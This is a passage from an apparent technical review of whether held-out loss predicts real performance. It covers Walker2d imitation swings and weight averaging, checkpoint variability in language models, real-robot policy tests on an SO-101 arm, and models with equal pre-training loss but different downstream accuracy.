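| New expert walks at every step | 0.012 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Dropout of 10% | 0.017 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Three times the weight decay | 0.021 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Batches 16 times larger | 0.022 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Faster decay of the learning rate | 0.012 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Averaging the weights | 0.013 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Most of the swing remained even with an unlimited supply of new data, so a shortage of data can't be the main cause. Dropout barely helped, larger networks did not solve the problem, and stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, made it worse. The standard four-layer network without a transformer's attention had a smaller swing (0.19) but a higher final loss (0.016).

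The last three changes all reduce the effect of noise in training. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, here 32, so part of every step is random. Larger batches give better estimates, a lower learning rate shrinks the random part of each step, and averaging cancels much of it afterwards. The batch size result is the weakest evidence of the three, since doubling the batch left the transformer's swing at 0.58. But the overall pattern supports the researchers' explanation, gradient variance amplification, in which the rollout magnifies random changes to the weights that hardly affect the prediction of a single action.

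The swings in reward occurred mostly before training finished. Nearly all the imitators in the main Walker2d comparison ended with rewards close to 1, because the learning rate had fallen to zero by then. The size of the swings also depended on the body. With the standard network, they were 0.37 for Hopper (a one-legged figure), 0.15 for a four-legged "ant" and 0.03 for a humanoid. The researchers concentrated on Walker2d partly because the ant and the humanoid had milder swings, so its results are not necessarily typical.

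### Why averaging helps

A rollout can magnify a tiny difference. Suppose a policy's actions multiply any deviation from the right path by 1.01 at each step. A deviation of one millimetre grows to about 21 metres in 1,000 steps. If the factor is 0.99, the deviation practically disappears. A small change in the parameters can move a policy from one case to the other, even though the two policies' actions are almost identical on the expert's own path. Block and colleagues proved that in such a system the gap in reward can grow exponentially with the length of the rollout, while the imitation loss grows only in proportion to that length. They also proved that the effect should not occur in sufficiently stable systems, where deviations do not grow, and their simulations of one such system showed no swings.

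The reward also drops abruptly when the walker falls over. The researchers modelled this with a single parameter θ, whose best value is μ. The loss is ½(θ − μ)², and the reward collapses once θ is more than a set distance from μ. Noise keeps θ moving around μ, and a higher learning rate makes it move further.

Averaging works on a second copy of the model. After each training step, the program updates the copy by

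average ← (1 − γ) · average + γ · current parameters

where γ is a small number. This is an exponential moving average, in which recent steps count most. Training itself continues as before. For noise with a variance of 1 and a cliff at a distance of 0.1, the one-parameter model gives these results once training has settled:

| Method | Loss, including the noise in the data | Share of checkpoints over the cliff |
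|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.02 | 0.505 | 32% |
| Learning rate 0.002 | 0.5005 | 0.2% |
| Learning rate 0.02, averaged with γ = 0.002 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |

Both remedies lower the loss by less than 1% but almost eliminate the falls. The loss curve is flat near its minimum, so a small distance from μ raises the loss very little, and most of the measured loss is noise that no model can remove. The reward, however, depends on which side of the cliff θ is on.

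The one-parameter model gives no reason to prefer averaging to a lower learning rate. Block and colleagues prefer averaging because high learning rates often help real networks learn, and low ones slow training. But the average needs frequent updates. When they updated it only once every 100 steps, it never produced a good walker.

In the real experiments, averaging left the final loss unchanged only when the learning rate also fell to zero. With a constant learning rate and 500 training walks, averaging raised the transformer's final reward from 0.60 to 0.97 and lowered its loss from 0.033 to 0.022. Someone choosing between those two models by held-out loss would have picked the one with the higher reward. The loss is much less useful for choosing between checkpoints from neighbouring steps of one run.

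### Neighbouring checkpoints that write different stories

A language model also acts on its own output. Block and colleagues trained a model with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. They gave it the openings of 1,000 held-out stories, cut at four different points, and had it always choose the most probable next token. This removed any randomness from sampling. They then counted how often the model's continuation changed from one training step to the next, over 100 steps at each of three stages:

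| Training step | Continuations that changed | With averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 | 89.2% | 4.9% |
| About 10,000 | 76.5% | 2.3% |
| About 15,000 | 53.0% | 1.1% |

In one example rollout, a boy and his dog quarrel over a ball until the boy's mother steps in. In the rollout from a few training steps later, when the loss is almost unchanged, a frog jumps out of a pit and returns the ball.

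These percentages measure only how much the text changed, not how good it was. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in their probabilities can reverse their order and lead to a different but equally good story. The experiment did not include a systematic assessment of the stories, so it is weaker evidence of a practical problem than the falls in Walker2d. Averaging also lowered the held-out loss, by about 0.04 in the best TinyStories run and 0.02 on Wikipedia.

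### Swings in larger models

Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on general instructions and measured answer quality by sampling 50 answers to each test question. Averaging the parameters over training made the scores steadier and higher, but the averaged model lagged behind because it still contained early, less trained parameters. Their correction adds back part of the distance the model has moved since the start. A constant learning rate with this corrected average gave the best results. The averaging strength that consistently gave the best task scores also raised the cross-entropy considerably, so choosing the averaging strength by loss would have led to a worse model.

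Scores also fluctuate during pre-training. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Individual questions kept switching between right and wrong late in training, and larger models were not consistently more stable. Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter run, the standard deviation between checkpoints was 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions and 0.6 points on the average over all tasks. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduced most of these fluctuations and slightly raised the scores. Multiple-choice answers are too short for errors to accumulate much, so the fluctuations are more likely to come from near-ties between options than from the error amplification seen in Walker2d.

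An agent can perform best after its held-out loss has passed its lowest point. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three versions of a training set. In all three runs, the held-out loss was lowest near step 600 and then rose. One agent performed best at step 600, but the other two performed best at step 1,396, the last step tested.

Some policies' success rates change little between checkpoints. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), a robot-control model's success rate on the simulated LIBERO tasks stayed between 96.47% and 97.40% from 30,000 to 50,000 updates, while its training loss kept falling. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), which tested policies on a real arm, found that averaging changed the held-out action error by at most 1.5% and that its effect on success was unclear.

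### Comparing two methods by one checkpoint each

When a comparison uses one checkpoint per method, part of the difference in scores depends on when the researchers stopped training. If the scores of two equally good models fluctuate independently, each with the 2.9-point standard deviation that Nishida and colleagues measured, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so a four-point lead could easily arise by chance. Many of the agent comparisons in earlier sections use one final model per method and report gaps of this size, although final models probably fluctuate less when the learning rate falls to zero.

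Picking each run's best checkpoint does not solve the problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, and a method with larger swings or more saved checkpoints benefits more from that luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 runs, mostly on mathematics. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points, yet choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than keeping the last one. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers worked better than choosing by loss, but the researchers could not establish that it beat keeping the last checkpoint.

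For a product, searching for a good checkpoint can still be worthwhile. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes testing checkpoints at finer intervals before choosing which model to release, because scores on a 19-item test fluctuated between nearby checkpoints of the reinforcement learning runs. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes averaging the last six checkpoints of pre-training, and reports that the result was consistently better than any one of them.

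It is better to compare methods by their average scores over several late checkpoints and several seeds. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) does this for some of its results and also reports averages over ten consecutive checkpoints. However, it moves the ten-checkpoint window earlier when the last score drops sharply, which can hide a late collapse. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a way to test whether a ranking is robust by drawing one of the last five checkpoints at random for each model, comparing the models again, and repeating this thousands of times to see how much the conclusion varies.

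## Robot policies: held-out loss against success on the arm

Each attempt to test a policy on a real robot takes minutes of a person's time, because someone has to put the objects back in place. Block and colleagues could test every checkpoint automatically in simulation, but a laboratory with a physical arm may manage only ten attempts per checkpoint. A reliable score from recorded data would save most of that work. The usual candidate is the loss on held-out demonstrations, which a person records by steering the arm through the task.

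In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), often called robomimic after its software, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues trained policies on simulated tasks such as lifting a cube or fitting a nut onto a rod. They tested checkpoints throughout training with 50 rollouts each. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss and the last checkpoint both had success rates 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint.

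Some of that gap is luck, though luck can't explain drops in success close to 100%. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 80% through 40 such tests, its best score would average about 91%, and a typical checkpoint would look 12% worse than the best one.

### Four policies and one measure of error

Simon Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* examines the question on a physical SO-101 arm, whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm has to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, held out 25, and arranged the rest into nested training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200. The study covers 82 final checkpoints and 930 rollouts of up to 30 seconds each, starting from ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

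The checkpoints belong to four types of policy. Each receives two camera images and the positions of the joints, and predicts a chunk, which is a sequence of future actions. Their losses measure different things:

| Policy | Starting point | What the loss compares | Steps executed per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | From scratch | Predicted actions and demonstrated actions | 100 |
| Diffusion Policy | From scratch | Predicted noise and the noise added to demonstrated actions | 24 |
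| SmolVLA | Pre-trained on other robot data | Predicted and true direction from noise to demonstrated actions | 50 |
| π0.5 | Pre-trained on other robot data | Predicted and true direction from noise to demonstrated actions | 50 |

Only ACT's loss is an error in the actions themselves. To put the policies on one scale, Cowling ran each of them on the held-out frames exactly as on the robot and measured how far its output was from the demonstrator's actions:

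action error = Σ |predicted action − demonstrated action| / (N · H · J)

The sum runs over N frames, the H steps the robot would execute before predicting again, and the J = 6 joints. Five joints are measured in degrees and the gripper on a scale from 0 to 100, so an action error of 5 means a joint is typically about five degrees off.

The four policies' scores are still not quite on the same scale, because predictions get worse further into the future and the scores cover different lengths of time. At 30 steps per second, ACT's score covers 3.3 seconds and Diffusion Policy's covers 0.8. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same H.

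### What the number of demonstrations explains

For every policy, more demonstrations led to lower action error and more successes. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. Lower action error is therefore correlated with more successes, but this could be only because both depend on the amount of data.

To check, Cowling assigned each checkpoint the average success rate for its policy and training-set size, simulated its rollouts 5,000 times at that rate, and correlated the simulated successes with the real action errors. In these simulations, action error gives no information about success beyond what the number of demonstrations gives. The table shows rank correlations, which are −1 when a lower error always goes with a higher success rate and 0 when the two are unrelated. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also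 trained it on shortened demonstrations.

| Policy | Actual correlation | Average (and 95% range) from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 (−0.95 to −0.82) | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 (−0.80 to −0.13) | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 (−0.78 to −0.42) | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, shortened demonstrations | −0.48 | −0.48 (−0.76 to −0.16) | +0.11 |
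| Diffusion Policy, full demonstrations | −0.23 | −0.34 (−0.70 to +0.29) | −0.16 |

The number of demonstrations alone would produce ACT's correlation of −0.88 between action error and success, so the error adds no information about a policy's success once the amount of training data is known. The error may follow the amount of data so closely because, with more demonstrations, the ball positions in held-out demonstrations are closer to those in training. In a typical held-out demonstration, the green ball was 19 mm from its nearest position in training when there were 12 training demonstrations, and 5 mm away when there were 200.

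The last column is weaker evidence than it seems. A companion paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), reports that two tests of the same checkpoint differed by two successes out of ten on average. With so much noise, even a perfect offline score could correlate poorly with the results of similar checkpoints. ACT's seeds, for example, differed on the robot by no more than chance would produce.

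SmolVLA's seeds are more informative because their rollouts differed by more than chance. Four seeds trained on the same 200 demonstrations moved the arm at all in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, but their action errors differed by only about 1%.

Training loss was misleading for comparing policies trained on different amounts of data. Cowling computed each policy's loss on the 12 demonstrations shared by all the training sets. The policies trained only on those 12 fitted them almost perfectly but did worst on the robot, while larger training sets were harder to fit. For ACT, higher loss went with higher success (a correlation of +0.86), so choosing the lowest training loss would have meant choosing the policies trained on the least data.

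Between policies, the order by action error was also almost the reverse of what one would want. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation across the table's five rows was +0.90. With only five items, a correlation this strong in one direction or the other arises by chance about one time in twelve, and the different values of H distort the comparison. The fair comparison is between SmolVLA and π0.5:

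| After 200 demonstrations | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out action error | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success in all rollouts | 38% | 73% |
| Success in rollouts in which the arm started | 71% | 73% |

### An arm that never starts

Almost all of the difference between these two policies comes from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm stayed in its rest pose until time ran out. Across all training sets, this happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and in none of π0.5's or ACT's. It happened in 96% of rollouts for Diffusion Policy trained on the full demonstrations. That policy had the lowest held-out action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

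Held-out demonstrations can't show a policy failing to start moving, because the demonstrator always moved eventually, and the held-out score can even favor this failure. Each recording begins with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds or 84 frames. In about 60 of those frames, the demonstrator stays still for at least the next 24 steps, which is all that Diffusion Policy's score covers. A policy that predicts no movement in those frames has almost zero error. On the robot, it then receives nearly the same image and predicts no movement again.

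Accumulated errors play no part in this failure, because the motionless arm never leaves the state in which the demonstrations begin.

The pauses are only part of the explanation. In the other 24 frames of a typical pause, the demonstrator is at most 24 steps from moving. A policy that matched the demonstrations would have a 29% chance of starting to move with each chunk, so it would almost certainly start within 30 seconds, which is time for 37 chunks. Diffusion Policy must have assigned staying still a far higher probability than the demonstrations justified, or something else on the test bench kept it from moving.

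Cowling ran the tests in dimmer light than the recordings. In brighter light, the same Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2, while SmolVLA's starts rose only from 32 to 36 of 50. A held-out set recorded under the training conditions can't reveal this sensitivity to lighting.

ACT and π0.5 were trained on the same recordings, including the pauses, and always started moving. ACT's long chunks may be part of the reason, since 100 steps last longer than a typical pause and so usually include some movement. But π0.5 executes 50 steps per chunk, as SmolVLA does, so chunk length can't fully explain the difference.

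Removing pauses from the training data gives the clearest evidence that they matter. Cowling cut the pause from the start of every demonstration, which removed 17.4% of all frames, and retrained Diffusion Policy. Across four combinations of training set and seed, the success rate rose from 5% (2 of 40 rollouts) to 49% (34 of 70). Across all policies trained on the shortened demonstrations, the arm failed to start in only 9% of rollouts.

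The new policies had slightly worse held-out scores, but they didn't necessarily predict actions less well, because the held-out set no longer contained the easy frames in which nothing moves. Nobody could have foreseen the tenfold increase in success from either set of scores.

Action error was more useful for predicting success once the arm had moved. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, action error had a correlation of only −0.18 with the share of rollouts that started, but −0.81 with success among those rollouts. The −0.81 covers training sets of all five sizes, so the amount of data may again account for much of it. Cowling recommends reporting the start rate separately from the success rate among started rollouts, and proposes an offline test for the start rate. The test would give a policy the opening frames of a demonstration and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within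 a second.

### Why the loss rises while the actions improve

Cowling also scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs of ACT, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA. ACT's held-out loss and action error fell slightly early on and then stayed flat. With every training set, the other two policies had their lowest held-out loss at the first saved checkpoint, a tenth of the way through training. By the end, the loss was two to five times as high. Over the same period, their action error stayed about level with small training sets and fell with large ones, by as much as 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

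The reason lies in how these policies produce an action. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated chunk of actions A with random noise ε:

mixture = τ · A + (1 − τ) · ε

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean actions). In flow matching, which SmolVLA and π0.5 use, the network receives the mixture and has to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the actions. The loss is the average squared error over all values of τ. Diffusion Policy predicts the noise instead, but the principle is the same. On the robot, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the network's predictions in several small steps until it reaches an action.

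When the input is pure noise, it contains no information about the right action, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all plausible actions. Suppose a gripper can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1), and the input doesn't yet indicate which side the demonstrator chose. The network's best prediction is 0, with a squared error of 1. Over later steps, the policy still settles on one side. It is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its average action error is 1.

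Later in training, the network has memorised its training examples and always predicts one side with full confidence. Suppose it is right 60% of the time on new examples. A wrong prediction is off by 2, so the average squared error is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the average action error is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The loss at this noise level has risen by 60%, even though the average action error has fallen by 20%.

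Cowling gives the same explanation in general terms, saying that long training on a fixed set of demonstrations teaches the network to pull any noisy input firmly towards actions it has seen. Comparing the losses at separate noise levels would test this explanation directly. Whether or not it is right, stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run after a tenth of its planned length, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

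Action error is also biased against policies that reach the ball by a good route the demonstrator didn't use. Among the policies trained from scratch, ACT had both the highest error and the most successes. Its long chunks are a better explanation for the high error than the one Cowling offers. Cowling suggests that ACT avoids the penalty for using a different route because it tends towards the average motion, and that this may help explain both results, but avoiding a penalty should lower ACT's error.

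### Deciding when to stop

Cowling still trusts held-out action error for deciding when to stop training and for finding broken runs. If a run uses the wrong list of demonstrations or a faulty recipe, its error stands out from that of similar runs. ACT came within 2% of its final error after 20,000 to 40,000 of its 100,000 training steps. Diffusion Policy trained on 100 or 200 full demonstrations was still improving when training ended. Its error fell by 4.6% and 5.7% over the second half. Cowling advises against using any held-out score to choose between seeds, converged checkpoints or types of policy.

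The advice on stopping assumes that success rises as action error falls during a run, but Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the robot. Cowling cites an earlier experiment by users of the robot-learning library LeRobot that casts some doubt on this assumption, because ACT's success in simulation rose by more than 15% while its held-out loss changed by only 2%.

A flat training loss is an even less reliable sign that a policy is ready. Cowling chose how long to train π0.5 from a pilot run whose training loss was flat from about step 4,000 to step 12,000. The pilot used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Policies trained this way for 6,000 steps succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts. Training the whole action-producing part of the model instead, for the same number of steps and on the same demonstrations, led to 130 successes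 in 200 rollouts. The pilot's loss probably flattened because adjusting so few parameters could reduce it little further, not because the policy had learned the task.

Cowling's results come from one task, one arm and one laboratory, with about ten rollouts for most checkpoints. With ten rollouts, a success rate near one half is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The large effects, such as the effect of cutting the pauses, are well beyond that. But the results can't show how often other tasks have a similar blind spot.

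### Six backbones with similar training losses

Simulation allows far more rollouts. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, compared six versions of a robot policy called ABot-M0, which differed in their backbone, the pre-trained model that processes images and instructions. They trained all six on the same demonstrations for 150,000 steps, then tested each on 50 two-armed tasks with 10,000 rollouts in total. The losses are averages over the last 10,000 steps, multiplied by 1,000:

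| Backbone | Training loss × 1,000 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | about 1.11 | 80.63% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | about 1.11 | 83.78% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | between 0.955 and 1.110 | 84.12% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | between 0.955 and 1.110 | 85.52% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.955 | 85.50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.958 | 83.83% |

Ma and colleagues plot the losses for the two middle rows, but the only figures they state are the range for all six backbones. The 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 have nearly equal losses, but the 4B version succeeded in 167 more of its 10,000 attempts. The two policies with losses near 1.11 differ by 315 successes. With so many rollouts, chance in testing is unlikely to explain either gap, but chance in training could, because there is only one seed per backbone.

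Held-out loss is somewhat informative here. The backbone with the lowest success rate also has one of the highest losses, and the two low-loss policies with exact figures did better on average than the two high-loss ones. But success rates span only five points, and ranking the policies by loss doesn't reproduce their ranking by success.

These are training losses, so a larger backbone may have a lower one partly because it memorises more. The formula also gives more weight to errors at higher τ. ABot-M0 predicts the clean actions, and the formula divides its error by 1 − τ to convert it into an error in direction, then squares the result. An error of a given size therefore counts 100 times as much at τ = 0.9, where the input is almost clean, as at τ = 0. A policy can lower its loss by making fine corrections to actions that are already nearly right, without getting better at choosing what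 to do.

Using the last logged training loss would have been even more misleading. For the 9B backbone, that loss was about 1.47, while the average over the last 10,000 steps was 0.958.

The two 4B backbones differ by only 0.02 points in average success, but in ordinary scenes the Qwen3-VL version pressed a bell in 57 of 100 attempts and the Qwen3.5 version in 15.

Ma and colleagues also trained a different policy, LingBot-VLA 2.0. Its training loss fell steadily from 0.39 to 0.02, but the policy succeeded in only 57.8% of rollouts. The developers' released version, whose published recipe uses about ten times as many training examples, succeeded in 89.7% of rollouts on the same tasks.

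### Scoring only the decisive moments

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) leave pauses and free movement through the air out of the score. They had an AI model watch each held-out demonstration and mark the moments when precision matters, such as grasping or inserting an object, then measured the squared action error only in those moments. A gripper carrying a bottle can take a higher or lower path without harm, but averaging over the whole demonstration counts the difference as an error, and such movements take up most of the recording.

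Their measure, CI-MSE, also averages overlapping predictions as the robot does during a rollout, and it allows a small shift in time so that a policy isn't penalised for closing the gripper a moment early.

The simulation comparison covered 27 checkpoints on a benchmark of 49 tasks. The rank correlation with success was −0.61 for the ordinary squared error and −0.87 for CI-MSE. Restricting the ordinary error to the marked moments gave −0.78, so most of the gain came from the choice of moments. The next table groups the checkpoints by what varied between them. Its last column shows how many percentage points of success are lost by choosing the policy with the lowest ordinary error instead of the best policy. Choosing the policy with the lowest CI-MSE matched the best policy's success rate in every group.

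| What varied | Checkpoints | Correlation, ordinary error | Correlation, CI-MSE | Success lost with ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 |
| Type of policy | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 |
| Form of low-rank adaptation | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 |
| Size of the part that produces actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 |
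| Vision-language backbone | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 |

In the first row, ordinary action error ranked five checkpoints of one run perfectly by success, which supports Cowling's advice on when to stop. In the second row, policies with higher ordinary errors tended to succeed more often, whereas in Cowling's results more data reliably meant a lower action error and a higher success rate. So even the link between action error and the amount of data may not carry over from one robot and task to another.

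Some of these groups are very small, and three policies fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. Huang and colleagues also tried different settings for their measure on the same 27 checkpoints, and the published settings were about the best, so −0.87 may be slightly too favourable. The measure still reached −0.80 without averaging predictions and −0.85 without the time shift.

On a physical arm, each comparison involved only four policies. CI-MSE ranked them perfectly for pouring water, both in new surroundings and with new objects, where the correlations between ordinary error and success were −0.80 and −1.00, respectively. CI-MSE did less well when different people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. For unplugging a cable in new surroundings, the correlation was +0.40 with either measure, and the same poor policy scored best on both. A change of operator alters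 which actions count as correct, so a policy can score worse simply because it learned another person's style.

CI-MSE would probably not detect Cowling's motionless arm, because it would leave out the moments before the first movement, which involve no contact with an object and need no precision. Leaving them out would stop rewarding a policy for staying still, but it would not penalise a policy that never reaches the grasp.

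## Language models with the same pre-training loss

The success of robots and agents can diverge from their loss, partly because they have to act on their own output. A pre-trained language model that picks an answer from a list doesn't have this problem, and researchers can measure its loss precisely on millions of tokens of held-out text. Two models with the same loss on that text can still perform differently on other tasks, depending on how close they are to the lowest possible loss and how similar their data and design are.

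### Artificial languages with a known entropy

The entropy of real text is unknown, so Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated text from programs whose probabilities they knew. One was a random grammar that built each sentence as a tree. Another was a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and writes a token in each. They also used OPT, a language model from Meta, limited to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. These programs could supply unlimited new text, so models could learn from it without memorising.

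The models learned to fill in blanks in a sentence instead of predicting the next token, but the loss was still cross-entropy. To measure how useful a model's internal features were, the researchers froze the model and trained a linear classifier on those features. For the grammar, the classifier had to predict the grammatical category at a particular place in a sentence's parse tree.

Larger models did better on these tests than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The gain was 6.9 points for the grammar, 4.5 for the hidden Markov model and 2.0 for the text from OPT. Training for longer after the held-out loss had levelled off also raised accuracy, by 1.6 points for the grammar and 4.0 for the hidden Markov model.

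Liu and colleagues also deliberately made a model's features less useful by adding a training objective that left its predictions almost unchanged. Finally, they considered a hypothetical model that looks up the correct probabilities for every sentence and uses them as its features. They could test this lookup table without building it because they could calculate the probabilities from the grammar.

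| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Sabotaged training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lowest possible loss for this grammar is 3.196. The ordinary model was 0.008 above it and the sabotaged model 0.010, about a quarter more. This larger error can't explain the sabotaged model's lower accuracy, because the lookup table makes no error and had the lowest accuracy. The true probabilities may contain the information the tasks require, but in a form that a linear classifier can't easily use.

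The sabotaged model and the lookup table, which nobody would train in practice, show only that perfect predictions do not guarantee useful features. The effects of model size and longer training are more relevant because they appeared in ordinary training.

### Why training might favour flat minima

Liu and colleagues propose a form of implicit bias as the explanation. When the parameters change slightly, the loss rises steeply around some solutions with minimal loss and slowly around others, known as flat minima. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvature in the direction of each parameter. A lower trace means a flatter minimum.

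A model with only two parameters, a and b, illustrates why training would drift towards flat minima. Suppose the model predicts a × b, and the correct answers average 1 but vary randomly with a variance of 1. If the loss is half the squared error, every pair of values with ab = 1 has the lowest expected loss, which is 0.5. The trace at these solutions is a² + b². It is 2 when both parameters are 1, and 4.25 when a = 2 and b = 0.5. With r as the error on the current example and η as the learning rate, one training step is

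a ← a − ηbr and b ← b − ηar

Squaring both and subtracting gives

new value of (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) · old value of (a² − b²)

Any small error, positive or negative, therefore brings the two parameters closer in size, toward the flattest solution, where they are equal. Since the answers are unpredictable, there is an error at almost every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the difference a² − b² halves in about 7,000 steps, while the loss changes by less than 1%. Halving the learning rate makes this take four times as long. If every answer were exactly 1, the error would be zero once ab = 1, and the parameters would stop changing.

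Liu and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent drifts in the same way in much larger models. Text is never fully predictable, so the random part of each training step never disappears. At a perfect solution, this randomness is greatest in the directions where the loss curves most. The parameters slowly move towards solutions with a lower trace. This takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², and larger batches slow the drift further. The proof assumes a very small learning rate and a smooth, connected set of perfect solutions. It doesn't cover AdamW, which the researchers used in their experiments.

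The measurements still fit the theory. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The trace also fell during the extra training after the loss had levelled off. It was lower in larger models, which fits the theory because a large network can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest solution should be at least as flat.

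It is less clear why flat solutions should transfer better to new tasks. Liu and colleagues proved that they do in one very simple case, in which a small transformer fills in a missing bracket in a sequence with equal numbers of left and right brackets. The model can count the brackets or combine many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both methods have zero loss, but counting is flatter. The new task is to count the surplus of one kind of bracket in sequences that need not balance. Given n training examples, the features of the flattest solution solve this task perfectly with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 99.9% for ten examples. For the other languages, the link between flatness and accuracy is only a correlation.

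The differences were clearest in models whose pre-training loss had nearly fallen to the entropy of their training text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching this point with real, large-scale data would have taken too much compute.

### Scores that follow the loss

There is strong evidence that loss predicts performance when it is further from its minimum. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pre-trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested the models on 12 tasks by prompting them, without fine-tuning.

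Du and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters after every 43 billion tokens of training. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. A large model early in training scored about the same as a small model that had reached the same loss much later. Because these were unfinished runs, they also trained 28 smaller models to completion on different amounts of text, and those points largely fell on a single curve too.

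The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 for HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage. It was weaker for exam questions, at −0.80 for MMLU and −0.83 for its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. On these exams, all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores rose. Scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, began to rise at about the same loss.

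*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Du and colleagues define it by pre-training loss instead, so a small model can acquire the ability if it trains for long enough.

The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed at the level of chance until the loss reached the threshold. Du and colleagues measured this to address the common objection that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a near miss. Another measure, the Brier score, improved earlier, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75. While their loss was above the threshold,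 the models did no better than this.

Because of these thresholds, two models with clearly different losses can have the same score on a task that neither can do yet.

Du and colleagues reply to Liu and colleagues that large language models are usually far from their minimum loss, and that prompting a model is different from fine-tuning it. Both points are fair, and some pre-training settings raise the loss but improve the model after fine-tuning. But Du and colleagues did not vary the training algorithm. Their correlations also come from a wide range of losses, so they can't show whether loss would correctly rank two models whose losses differ by 0.01.

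### Forecasting accuracy from loss

If scores follow loss, it should be possible to forecast the scores of large models from small ones. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis et al., 2024) forecasts average performance over many tasks, while *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu et al., 2024) forecasts performance on each task separately. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) examines which changes to a model alter the relation between its pre-training loss and its loss on other tasks.

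| Work | What stayed the same | What varied | Size of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Tokenizer, and the training text within each comparison | Model size, amount of text | Within 1 point for the average of 17 tasks |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Mix of training text, architecture | Model size, amount of text | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average for 8 separate tasks |
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Training text | Architecture, tokenizer, model size, optimiser settings | Average task losses 0.02 to 0.18 apart at nearly equal pre-training loss |

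Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula

average error = ε − k · exp(−γL)

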